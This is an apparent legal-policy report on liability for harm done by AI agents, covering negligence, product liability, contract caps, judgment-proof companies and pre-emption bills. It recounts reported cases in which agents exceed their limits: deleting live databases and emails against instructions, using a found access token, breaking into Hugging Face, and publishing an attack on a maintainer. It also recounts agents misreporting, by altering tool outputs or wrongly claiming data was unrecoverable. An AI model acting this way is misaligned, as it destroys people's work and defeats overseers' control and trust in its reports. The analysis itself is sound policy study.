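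A customer cheated by a human salesman can sue him for fraud and recover purely financial losses. If the seller is an AI agent, the customer cannot sue the agent, and its developer is not liable for fraud because it did not intend to cheat anyone. The customer can only sue the developer for negligence, but the developer owes no duty to prevent purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem". In his example, a developer's carelessness causes its sales agent to defraud a consumer, and nobody is liable under existing negligence doctrine.

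### Product liability

Under strict product liability, the clinic would not have to prove carelessness. But this applies only to companies that make or sell the product, so the clinic could use it against the developer but not the retailer or its employee.

US law is unclear on whether an AI agent counts as a product. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let a case against Character Technologies proceed, including claims that treated its chatbot as a product. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four related ones, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

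Even if courts accept that agents are products, product liability covers only those that a company sells or distributes. Ramakrishnan points out that this excludes internal deployment, the theft of a model and many open-source releases. OpenAI was not supplying a product to anyone when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a product liability claim over the break-in would probably have failed.

In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but Whittaker reports the taskforce's view that the Act currently covers AI only inside physical goods such as robots. That may change, as the Law Commission is reviewing the Act in its *Product liability* project, which is taking responses until 14 January 2027.

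The EU has already revised its Product Liability Directive. Member states must bring the new version into national law by 9 December 2026, and it will apply to products that companies place on the market after that date. According to Solicitors Journal, the directive treats software and AI systems as products, whether standalone or part of a device. Manufacturers are strictly liable for damage caused by defective products. Claimants must still prove the defect, but a court can presume one if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. This gives claimants in product cases some of the help with proof that the abandoned AI Liability Directive had promised.

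The dental clinic would gain little from this because, under Articles 5 and 6 of the directive, only natural persons can claim. Even they cannot claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes or for data used for professional purposes. A person could have a claim if an agent destroyed their family photographs, but a business would have none if an agent wrecked its servers. The directive therefore gives developers a much stronger reason to protect consumers than to protect businesses such as Hugging Face.

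### Abnormally dangerous activities

A few activities already carry strict liability, such as blasting with explosives, the usual American example. American courts look mainly at whether the activity creates a serious risk that reasonable care cannot remove, and whether it is unusual. England and Singapore have a narrower rule from the Victorian case of *Rylands v Fletcher*, which applies when someone brings a dangerous thing onto land and it escapes.

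The lawyer Donald Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care in using agents can't eliminate the risk to third parties. It probably is adequate for the retailer's storage agent, because such software is becoming common and simple precautions would have saved the clinic's records. A better candidate for strict liability is a test in which a developer removes an agent's usual protections and sets it to exploit security flaws. Even then, the defendant could argue that care would have controlled the risk. OpenAI's own estimate that monitoring would have exposed its agents more than a day before the break-in supports that argument, but it also supports a negligence claim.

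This kind of liability would fall on whoever carries out the activity, so developers would be liable for their own tests and deployers for the agents they put to work. The Singapore group thought this would spare victims and users complicated disputes over how to divide the blame, but it worried about liability without clear limits and about moral hazard. Solicitors Journal reports another objection, that strict liability treats careful and careless companies alike. In Shavell's model, however, a strictly liable company still gains from taking care.

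### An employer's liability for its workers

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the retailer's employee carelessly told the agent to delete everything it could reach, the clinic could sue the retailer for the employee's mistake. It could likewise sue the developer for a careless engineer's mistake.

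On the taskforce's view, though, nobody is vicariously liable for the agent's own actions, because an AI system is not a person. The retailer would have been automatically liable if a human employee had carelessly deleted the clinic's records, but when an agent deletes them, the clinic must show that a person was careless or a product was defective. This could give companies a reason beyond saving wages to replace workers with agents, because doing so may remove some of their liability.

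Organisations with duties they can't delegate are a small exception. Whittaker gives the example of an NHS trust, which cannot escape its duty to patients by arguing that another company's AI tool was defective. A retailer owes no such duty to a clinic it has never heard of.

Some scholars would close the gap by making companies vicariously liable for their agents' "torts". The victim of the fraudulent sales agent could then sue the company as if the agent were a human employee. Ramakrishnan thinks this faces serious conceptual difficulties. One obvious difficulty is that a court would have to decide what counts as carelessness in an AI agent, and whether to compare the agent with a competent person or with other AI agents.

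### Proposals for changing the rules

Ramakrishnan prefers to reform negligence law and suggests two changes. First, he says courts should require developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. This duty would cover financial and emotional harm in appropriate cases, so it would close much of the gap in liability. Second, he proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", under which a clearly flawed action by a model would be enough evidence of carelessness for the case to go to a jury. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken care.

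The clinic would benefit from both changes, because breaking into a server with somebody else's password looks much like a crime. Its lawyers could rely on the break-in itself without having to reconstruct how the developer tested the agent. The developer would have more reason to prevent conspicuous misbehaviour, but it could still defend itself by showing that it took good precautions. Ramakrishnan wants to keep that defence so that developers do not withhold capabilities that benefit outsiders.

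Herbosch agrees that tort law needs adjustment, not replacement, and that benefits to outsiders matter. But he regards AI agents as largely similar to traditional products. He would classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which in American law is a departure from a product's intended design. Manufacturers are strictly liable for such defects, so this would encourage developers to improve their data even where no court could observe the effort. Ramakrishnan thinks it is probably wrong to describe egregious flaws in foundation models as manufacturing defects. This objection seems justified for an agent that misbehaves because it was rewarded for completing tasks by any means, since its data may not be faulty at all. Herbosch's product analogy is more convincing for the narrow systems he mostly has in mind than for the general-purpose agents of late 2026.

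Yao bases liability on the point at which an agent departed from what a person had authorised. The main evidence would be the log, a time-stamped record of instructions, actions and approvals. If the agent pursued the person's goal by an unauthorised method, Yao compares it to an independent contractor. A client who orders a result without controlling the method is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs, so responsibility shifts towards the developer or deployer that let the agent take risky steps unchecked. If the agent substituted a new goal, Yao calls this "autonomous drift" and compares it to an employee who abandons his work for a private errand. In that case the user is not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

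In the clinic's case, the log might show that the agent mistook the records for the retailer's own files, which would mean it was pursuing the right goal by a bad method. If it had instead entered the servers to take computing power for some purpose of its own, it would have drifted.

Yao also considers a real case with an outside victim. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly let it write blog posts and had not reviewed this one. Yao thinks the operator's liability depends on how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted and whether there were warning signs. The developer may bear the main liability if its system could publish such attacks without detailed permissions or a review step.

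Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that would tell developers what care requires. Agents would have to get approval for high-risk actions, show how certain they are and where their information comes from, check regularly that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody could secretly alter. A court could verify most of this without understanding the model. It could also hold missing or incomplete logs against a company, which would remove much of the advantage of keeping poor records. Yao concedes that people may get used to approving requests without reading them, in which case a company could meet the standard without making anyone much safer.

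Another drawback of the contractor analogy is that a company may have a better defence if it supervises its agents less closely, because the analogy excuses users who did not control the agent's methods. Yao reduces the problem by assigning some fault to users who knowingly grant blanket authority, but a retailer might still prefer to know as little as possible about what its agent could do.

Other commentators would make liability stricter as agents become more autonomous, using an analogy with animals described in Solicitors Journal. The keeper of a domesticated animal is typically liable only if at fault or aware that the animal is dangerous, whereas the keeper of a wild animal may be strictly liable. A predictable tool would be treated like a domesticated animal, and a highly autonomous agent with broad permissions like a wild one. An agent's keeper is most naturally its deployer, so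 the rule would encourage businesses to choose agents with narrower powers. But autonomy alone is a poor measure of danger, because an unsupervised agent on a sealed computer threatens nobody, while a supervised agent could empty a bank account after one mistaken approval.

These proposals differ most if everyone in the example took reasonable care. Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, the clinic bears its own loss unless a jury infers carelessness from what the agent did. The developer pays under Herbosch's if poor training data caused the harm, and under Yao's if the agent drifted. Under the animal analogy, the retailer pays if the agent was autonomous enough to count as a wild animal.

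The choice between negligence and strict liability depends largely on how often developers are careless in ways that outsiders cannot prove. If this is common, negligence will deter too little unless courts ease the burden of proof, as Ramakrishnan and Yao both suggest, or adopt strict liability. If it is rare, strict liability will add less to safety and may mainly discourage useful releases. The OpenAI case suggests that carelessness can be hard for outsiders to prove. The most telling evidence about the company's monitoring was its employees' warnings to executives, which became public when a newspaper reported them eleven weeks after the break-in. A lawsuit might have forced OpenAI to hand over the same messages, but a victim has to decide whether to sue before seeing them.

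Congress could settle some of these questions before the courts do. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want to hold the makers and users of advanced AI models civilly and criminally liable for misuse of the models. They argue that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents.

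## What can a paying customer recover when an agent does damage?

The dental clinic had no contract with the retailer or the developer, so no contract could limit its claim. But if the storage agent had deleted the retailer's own sales records, the retailer could ask the developer to pay only on the terms it accepted when it signed up. Most business customers accept the developer's standard form, which settles in advance how much of a loss each side will bear.

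### What the standard terms provide

A disclaimer removes promises that the law would otherwise read into a sale, such as a promise that the product is fit for its purpose. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover business use of its Claude models, the service comes "as is" and the customer decides when a human should check the results. In its May 2025 business agreement, OpenAI promises that the service will match its documentation and disclaims nearly every other promise.

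Some newer clauses deal with agents directly. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users of its personal agents, called dots, "responsible for actions they take". The user must supervise an agent as closely as the task requires, watch the accounts it can spend from and raise any mistaken payment with the bank. These terms override a customer's main agreement if the two conflict. OpenAI could cite them against a customer like Geoffrey Fowler, whose agent bought eggs in 2025, though he could reply that the agent was not acting on his behalf when it made a purchase he had never authorised. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections for such mistakes "murky".

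The liability cap matters most when the loss is large. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms both capped liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. Anthropic's cap was still in its terms in late November 2026. OpenAI's was still in its terms on 21 October 2026, when ConductAtlas, a service that monitors online terms, last captured them. ConductAtlas' record *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes OpenAI's exceptions from a version dated 1 January 2026.

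OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence (care far below the ordinary standard) or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's cap excludes only indemnities and expressly covers claims in negligence and strict product liability. The law also limits what both companies can cap. California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with most customers outside Europe, does not let a company contract out of responsibility for its own fraud or wilful wrongdoing. The caps are therefore most likely to hold against claims of ordinary carelessness, which would otherwise encourage developers to take reasonable care.

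An indemnity is a promise to pay for someone else's liability. Both developers promise to defend business customers against claims that the service infringes intellectual property, such as copyright, but neither promises to defend them against a claim that an agent deleted a stranger's files. Customers can owe the developer a wider indemnity. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customers must cover outsiders' claims related to any application they build on its models, and the cap does not apply to indemnities.

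Suppose the retailer had built its storage agent on an OpenAI model and the dental clinic had won $300,000 from OpenAI. OpenAI could ask the retailer for the whole sum plus legal fees, while the retailer's own claim against OpenAI for an equal loss would be capped at one year of the fees it pays OpenAI. Courts often require clear wording before making one company pay for another's carelessness, so OpenAI might not succeed. If it did, the clinic would keep its money, but the loss would deter the deployer rather than the developer. Anthropic's customers owe a narrower indemnity, which covers claims related to their inputs or to uses that Anthropic's rules prohibit.

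Both companies also require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. Under Anthropic's terms, the two sides must first spend 45 days trying to settle, and then a single arbitrator hears the case in San Francisco or Dublin. The customer also gives up the right to join a class action, in which many people with similar claims share the cost of one lawsuit. Arbitration is usually private, so other customers with the same problem may never hear about the case.

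### A $500,000 loss

If the retailer pays $2,000 a month and loses data worth $500,000, it can recover at most $24,000 under a twelve-month cap, or 4.8% of the loss. If it signed up only three months ago, it has paid $6,000 and can recover at most that amount, or 1.2% of the loss.

The customer may recover less than the cap, because Anthropic's terms first exclude certain kinds of loss, including lost data, profits and revenue. A customer whose only loss is data could therefore recover nothing. OpenAI's business terms exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits, but don't mention data, so a customer has a better chance of recovering the cost of rebuilding a database. If OpenAI has broken its own security commitments, the customer can also claim indirect losses, but the cap still applies.

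Consumers face even lower limits. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's consumer terms limit liability to six months of fees or $100, whichever is greater, and OpenAI's limit it to twelve months of fees or $100. Somebody paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from OpenAI, whatever the agent destroyed. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude also deleted a year of the professor's lecture notes. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will not let manufacturers limit their strict liability to consumers by contract, but it excludes data used for professional purposes, so it would probably not cover lecture notes.

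A cap based on fees limits the developer's liability according to what the customer pays for the agent, but the agent can destroy work worth far more than that. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped months of work on a finished season.

Suppose 1,000 businesses like the retailer each have a 2% chance of losing $500,000 of data in a year. A $2m safeguard that halved that chance would save the customers an expected $5m, but it would save the developer at most $240,000 in damages (1% × $24,000 × 1,000). The developer will not buy the safeguard unless it expects to gain or keep enough business to cover the difference.

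### What happened in four publicised cases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database during a "code freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he was able to recover it.

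Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund (SFist, 2025). Hua and colleagues note that the refund depended on Masad's goodwill. It also covered only the price of the product, not the damage the agent did. The changes to Replit's software were more valuable. Replit began automatically separating test databases from live ones, improved its tools for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot change anything. Masad announced these fixes within days of Lemkin's posts on social media, without any sign of a legal claim, so publicity seems a more likely cause than liability.

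OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) at Meta, connected it to her main email inbox after it had worked well for weeks on a less important one. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told it to suggest what to delete and do nothing until she approved. It deleted more than 200 emails and kept going when she tried to stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

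*Incident 1542* (AI Incident Database, 2026) says only that the agent tried to delete her emails. It also reports Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction during "context compaction", in which the software shortens the earlier parts of a conversation that has grown too long for the model. Yue was a deployer with no obvious company to claim from, because OpenClaw is free software and there were no fees to refund. Fortune (2026) treats the episode mainly as an embarrassment for an AI safety expert.

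A loss at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, involved a longer chain of companies. In late April 2026, PocketOS was using Cursor's coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, recounts that the agent hit a credential problem while working in a test environment. While looking for a workaround, it found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. The token gave access to PocketOS's account with its cloud provider, and the agent used it to delete the volume that stored the live database. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that the deletion took nine seconds.

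Mallett mistakenly describes Cursor, which supplied the agent, as operated by Anthropic, which supplied the model. A customer could easily make the same mistake and claim from the wrong company. PocketOS would normally have to claim from Cursor under Cursor's terms, and Cursor would have to claim from Anthropic under a separate contract with its own cap on liability. The car rental businesses would claim from PocketOS, which could end up owing them for losses it could not recover from Cursor or Anthropic.

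*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a rare case in which a tribunal ordered a deployer to pay, though it involved a chatbot rather than an agent. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

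British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded him C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers "sending businesses the bill" for policies that their chatbots invent.

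| Case | Loss | Payment to the victim | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Live database, later restored | Chief executive promised a refund | Separate test and live databases; better recovery tools |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Reportedly more than 200 emails | None known | Unclear |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Live database | None known | Unclear |
| Air Canada, 2022–24 | Discount on an air fare | C$812.02, by order of a tribunal | Unclear |

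Moffatt, who had the smallest loss, was the only customer awarded payment. Unlike the others, he had a screenshot proving what the chatbot had told him, a loss that was easy to calculate, and access to a cheap tribunal. A business with a ruined database would have a much more complicated case, which a private arbitrator would probably hear.

### Who holds the records

To recover even the capped amount, a customer usually has to show that the developer broke a promise or was careless. To recover more than OpenAI's cap, it has to show gross negligence. Much of the evidence is in logs of what the agent read, what it did and which safeguards were running, and the customer often has to get those logs from the provider it is claiming against. With only $24,000 at stake, few customers will pay an expert to analyse the logs, so a cap can lower q as well as D.

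The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for a record of what it did. Replit's agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could restore his data. Hua and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which found that in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, agents had altered what their software tools reported. A language model can also write a plausible confession after a mistake without having any reliable record of the cause.

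A customer who cancels right after an agent does damage could lose records that would support a claim. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires the company to delete a customer's content within 30 days of termination, unless the law requires it to keep the content. The same agreement sets aside 60 days for informal talks before arbitration, so the records could be gone before arbitration begins. A customer can reduce this risk by asking for the records before cancelling, or at least by giving notice of a claim, which may oblige OpenAI to preserve them.

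Some customers have their own records. Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise accounts may be able to see logs of their employees' use, and a company that runs an agent on its own computers can record each action. A small business or a consumer using an agent on the provider's servers is less likely to be able to do either.

Hua and colleagues propose that, after each action, software sign a digital fingerprint of the log so far and send it to the customer. The provider keeps the full log, but if anyone later alters an entry, the log will no longer match the fingerprint. If the provider doesn't produce a matching log within three days of a complaint, it loses the case and the customer receives money the provider has set aside.

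In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the method found at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. This rose to 79.8% when the agents' software was changed to record permissions and other security information in a structured form. The method wrongly reported violations in about 7% of cases. It depends on the provider installing the recording software properly, and it can check only rules precise enough for a computer to apply, such as a list of people the agent may email. It would settle whether Yue had approved a deletion, but not whether a developer had tested its agent well enough.

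### Can customers protect themselves?

A cap on damages need not make the developer careless if customers can give it another reason to take care. In the earlier example, the $2m safeguard would cost $2,000 for each of the 1,000 customers and save each an expected $5,000, so they should be willing to pay a higher price for it, whatever the contract says about damages. A low cap can also encourage customers to keep backups, which they would have less reason to do if they expected full compensation. This is useful because customers know what their data is worth and can often protect it cheaply.

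This works only if customers can tell which agents are safer. A developer confident in its safeguards could show it by offering a higher cap, which would cost a careless rival more to match. The standard terms show little sign of such competition. OpenAI and Anthropic both cap their liability to business customers at twelve months' fees, and ConductAtlas finds clauses that limit or exclude liability on 281 of the 343 platforms it follows. A customer that switches supplier to get a better agent will probably still get a similar contract.

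Large customers can sometimes negotiate. In April 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, approved a special version of OpenAI's agreement. It drops the customer's promise to indemnify OpenAI and the arbitration clause, and it lifts the cap for fraud and for death or injury caused by negligence. These changes may owe little to the government's bargaining power, because federal law limits when agencies can promise open-ended indemnities and provides its own procedure for contract disputes. The twelve-month cap still applies to an ordinary loss of data. However, the agreement gives priority to each customer's order form, where a big buyer could negotiate a higher cap that outsiders would never see, though a company paying $2,000 a month is unlikely to get one.

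A customer can also punish a careless supplier by leaving, and no contract can cap the revenue the supplier then loses. But customers who suffer a loss do not always turn against the supplier. Lemkin told Fortune that Replit's fixes were "good, important steps", though he thought such coding tools were not yet ready for many commercial uses. A customer who has built a product on one platform may prefer to stay with a supplier that has just fixed a fault rather than bear the cost of moving.

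Restricting what an agent can do is probably the customer's best protection, but it can easily fail. Yue and Lemkin gave their agents clear instructions, which the agents did not follow. An account that could read emails but not delete them would have protected Yue even after the agent lost her instruction. PocketOS had put its agent in a test environment, but the agent found a token that opened the live system. To limit an agent's permissions, a company needs to know about every credential the agent might find, and many small companies do not know about all of them.

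The developer can often add such a restriction with less effort than its customers can. Replit separated test and live databases once for all its users, each of whom would previously have had to think of doing so. This is a reason to keep some liability with the developer even where customers could in theory protect themselves.

Bargaining can at best protect the people who take part in it, which leaves out strangers such as the dental clinic.

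## What happens to deterrence when a company cannot be made to pay in full?

No contract caps what a stranger such as the dental clinic can claim, but the clinic can collect only what the company can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how a shortage of assets changes a company's behaviour before any harm occurs. A company with $30,000 that might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as costing $30,000, because that is all it can lose.

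Suppose a company with $50m in assets deploys an agent that has a 3% chance of causing $1bn of harm, and a safeguard would cut the chance to 2%. The safeguard saves society an expected $10m (1% × $1bn). It saves the company only $0.5m (1% × $50m), even if the company is certain to lose in court. If the safeguard costs $2m, the company goes without it.

The $50m should include everything the owners would lose in a bankruptcy. A start-up with little cash may still be worth a lot to its investors, which gives it more reason to be careful than its cash alone would. A failing company has very little reason to be careful, because its owners have little left to lose.

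A shortage of assets also encourages companies to take risks they should avoid altogether. Even with the safeguard, the agent would cause an expected $20m of harm, of which the company would expect to pay $1m. A deployment that earned $5m would therefore benefit the company but leave society much worse off. Shavell's example is an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant because it has only $100m to lose from an accident that could cost billions. Safety regulation can force such a company to take precautions, but it does not remove the incentive to take these risks, because the company still does not pay in full for the harm that remains.

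Economists have found an exception in which a company short of assets spends too much on care. If an accident would bankrupt the company, victims could not claim the money it had spent on safeguards, so safeguards effectively cost it slightly less. When the risk of an accident is 2%, the discount is only about 2%, so the effect hardly matters for rare disasters. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that the exception never arises with precautions that reduce only the size of the harm.

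### Does negligence work better than strict liability here?

The problem is milder under negligence, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. In the example, a company without the safeguard expects to pay 3% × $50m, or $1.5m, and a company with it expects to pay nothing. The company will therefore spend up to $1.5m on the safeguard, compared with $0.5m under strict liability. It will still refuse a safeguard that costs $2m. To be willing to buy it, the company would need assets of more than $67m under negligence, or $200m under strict liability.

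Ramakrishnan treats this as a reason to prefer negligence for AI developers. He imagines a developer with $5bn in assets and a 2% chance of causing a $200bn catastrophe. It can adopt one of three safety regimes:

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Cost plus society's expected harm | Cost plus developer's expected payment under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000m | $100m |
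| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,010m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but a strictly liable developer will choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the developer a significant incentive to go further. His figures support this for the advanced regime. If a court would accept that regime as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50m on it and owe no damages, rather than face an expected cost of $60m.

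The incentive is too weak to make the developer install the comprehensive regime, which costs twice what the developer would expect to lose if it took no precautions. Yet a court that applied the Hand formula would require that regime, because spending the extra $150m prevents an expected $800m of harm. The developer would then do best to install the basic regime and risk being found negligent. When a defendant cannot pay in full, a court may therefore get more safety by setting a lower standard of care.

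### Companies with little to lose

Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, however much harm their company does. This rule, limited liability, makes it easier to raise money for risky ventures, but it also lets a large corporate group give dangerous work to a subsidiary with few assets. American courts can make the parent pay, which is called piercing the corporate veil, but they usually do so only if the parent has abused the arrangement. Shavell lists veil piercing among the remedies for companies that cannot pay in full because it can impose liability on someone who has money at stake and controls the risk. A subsidiary protects the parent less if the parent's own staff ran the test or made the safety decisions, since a victim can then sue the parent for its own carelessness.

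A small deployer may be unable to pay in full even without such an arrangement. A two-person business can rent the same model as a bank and connect it to the same internet, so the harm its agent can do isn't limited by what the business could pay. If the retailer whose agent wiped the dental clinic's records had been a one-person shop, the clinic might never have collected its $300,000. The clinic could still have sued the developer, but it would have had to prove that the developer had been careless too.

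Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, can leave a victim with no one to sue who could pay. The person running the agent may be anonymous or penniless, and the developer may be unable to see what the model is doing or shut it down. Ramakrishnan points out that victims of a cyberattack would struggle even to show which open model the attacker had used. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can log every use, and those logs could become evidence. Liability law can therefore give developers an incentive to choose the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, a court could treat that choice as careless in itself, which reduces the incentive but does not remove it.

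### Harms that are too large or too scattered

Some possible harms would bankrupt even the richest developers. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth less than $1tn can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1tn in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5tn. Under strict liability, it will choose the second, because either disaster would take everything it has. For the same reason, it gains nothing from a precaution that would only reduce the damage, such as a faster way to shut down its agents, if the remaining damage would still bankrupt it.

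AI makes very large losses more likely because many businesses depend on the same few models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could cause losses at many companies at once. It warns that a catastrophe with about $100bn of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown. Much of that loss would be purely financial, and negligence law often leaves such losses uncompensated, so a developer might owe nothing for most of the damage even if it could afford to pay.

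A rich company may also escape liability because nobody traces the harm to it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call this the "disappearing defendant" problem and distinguish it from the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company has $20bn but only a 5% chance of being sued successfully for the $1bn harm. It would value the original safeguard at $0.5m (1% × 5% × $1bn), the same as the company with $50m would.

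The two companies behave differently if a safeguard makes the harm smaller instead of less likely. At a 2% risk, halving the $1bn harm saves the hard-to-trace company an expected $0.5m. The company with $50m saves nothing, because the smaller harm would still bankrupt it.

Harm spread across many people weakens deterrence, as untraceable harm does. An agent that costs each of a million people $50 does $50m of damage, but few of them will sue over $50. A class action can combine small claims, but only after somebody has worked out which company to sue.

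### Limits set by law

The law can also reduce what a solvent company pays to a victim who has identified it, for example through rules on shared fault. Haykel counts four American states, plus the District of Columbia, where a victim who is even 1% to blame recovers nothing. Another 12 states reduce the damages in proportion to the victim's share of the blame, and 33 do the same but award nothing once that share reaches about half. If the dental clinic had kept using a password it knew had leaked, and a court put 10% of the blame on it, the clinic would lose a tenth of its damages in most states and all of them in Alabama.

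Some legislators want to protect developers more directly. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in February 2026, would shield developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms" such as mass deaths or injuries. According to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), the shield would apply only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. A developer that met these conditions would not be liable for critical harms caused by ordinary negligence. The bill would reduce deterrence most for the richest developers, since a company with $50m already had little to lose.

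Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would create an incident reporting system and make developers liable for certain harms to children. PPC Land traces SB 3444 as far as a committee deadline in late April, and the bill does not appear to have become law.

Other proposals, called safe harbours, would give developers some immunity in exchange for audits or disclosure. California's SB 813 would let the state's attorney general license private bodies to audit developers. A developer that passed would gain a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from claims over errors their systems make when used by licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers. To qualify, developers would have to publish details of how their systems work and fail, and would lose the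 protection if they acted recklessly or fraudulently.

The best argument for a safe harbour is that it can prompt precautions that the threat of damages cannot. A company that could never pay for a catastrophe may still submit to an audit if that protects it from smaller claims. It can also be more open with the auditors when it has less reason to fear that its records will help a plaintiff.

The main objection to giving audited companies immunity is that an audit may not show whether an agent is safe. OpenAI's own safeguard did not stop Operator from buying eggs for Geoffrey Fowler without his approval. Haykel adds that auditors who compete for clients may become lenient, that a good audit can be out of date within weeks, and that the most careless companies may not apply. He suggests narrower versions, such as a cap on damages, or immunity from customers' claims but not from outsiders'.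 The second would weaken deterrence less than full immunity, because customers can still bargain or leave.

### Can the federal government override state law?

Most American liability rules and AI safety laws come from the states, so Congress could weaken them by passing a federal law that overrides, or pre-empts, them. It had not done so by late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes three attempts that did not involve a statute. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. In March 2026, the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as partly pre-empted.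 EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither a president nor an agency has the power to pre-empt state AI laws.

Legal pressure may weaken a law without a court ruling. Colorado faced lawsuits over its AI Act from the Justice Department and from Elon Musk's company xAI. In May, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a weaker law based mainly on giving people notice.

In Congress, the main proposals come from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In June they released a draft of the Great American AI Act, with a clause pre-empting state laws for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought the pre-emption so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good.

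Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would keep generally applicable law, which should include ordinary negligence law, so its main effect on liability would be indirect. State reporting and audit rules can produce the evidence that a negligence claim needs, and the bill's effect would depend largely on whether the federal replacements produced as much. PolicyRisk notes that the bill would exempt auditors' reports from freedom of information requests and give auditors broad immunity. Victims might then find it harder to learn what an audit had found, and they would have little chance of holding a lax auditor liable.

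LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. In September Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that no AI bill from the summer's committee votes had reached the House floor. In November Trahan proposed changing the bill to override only weaker state laws. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard is possible.

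| Measure | Main effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | Federal lawsuits and funding pressure against state AI laws | In force, but not a statute |
| Federal Trade Commission statement | Would treat some state AI laws as pre-empted | Proposed |
| Colorado's replacement law | Weaker duties than the 2024 AI Act | Signed in May 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Three-year limit on state AI laws | Discussion draft |
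| FRONTIER Act | No new state duties on developers in three areas | Pending in the House; sponsor seeks changes |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Immunity for catastrophic harm | Not known to have passed |
| California SB 813 | Defence for audited developers | Not known to have passed |
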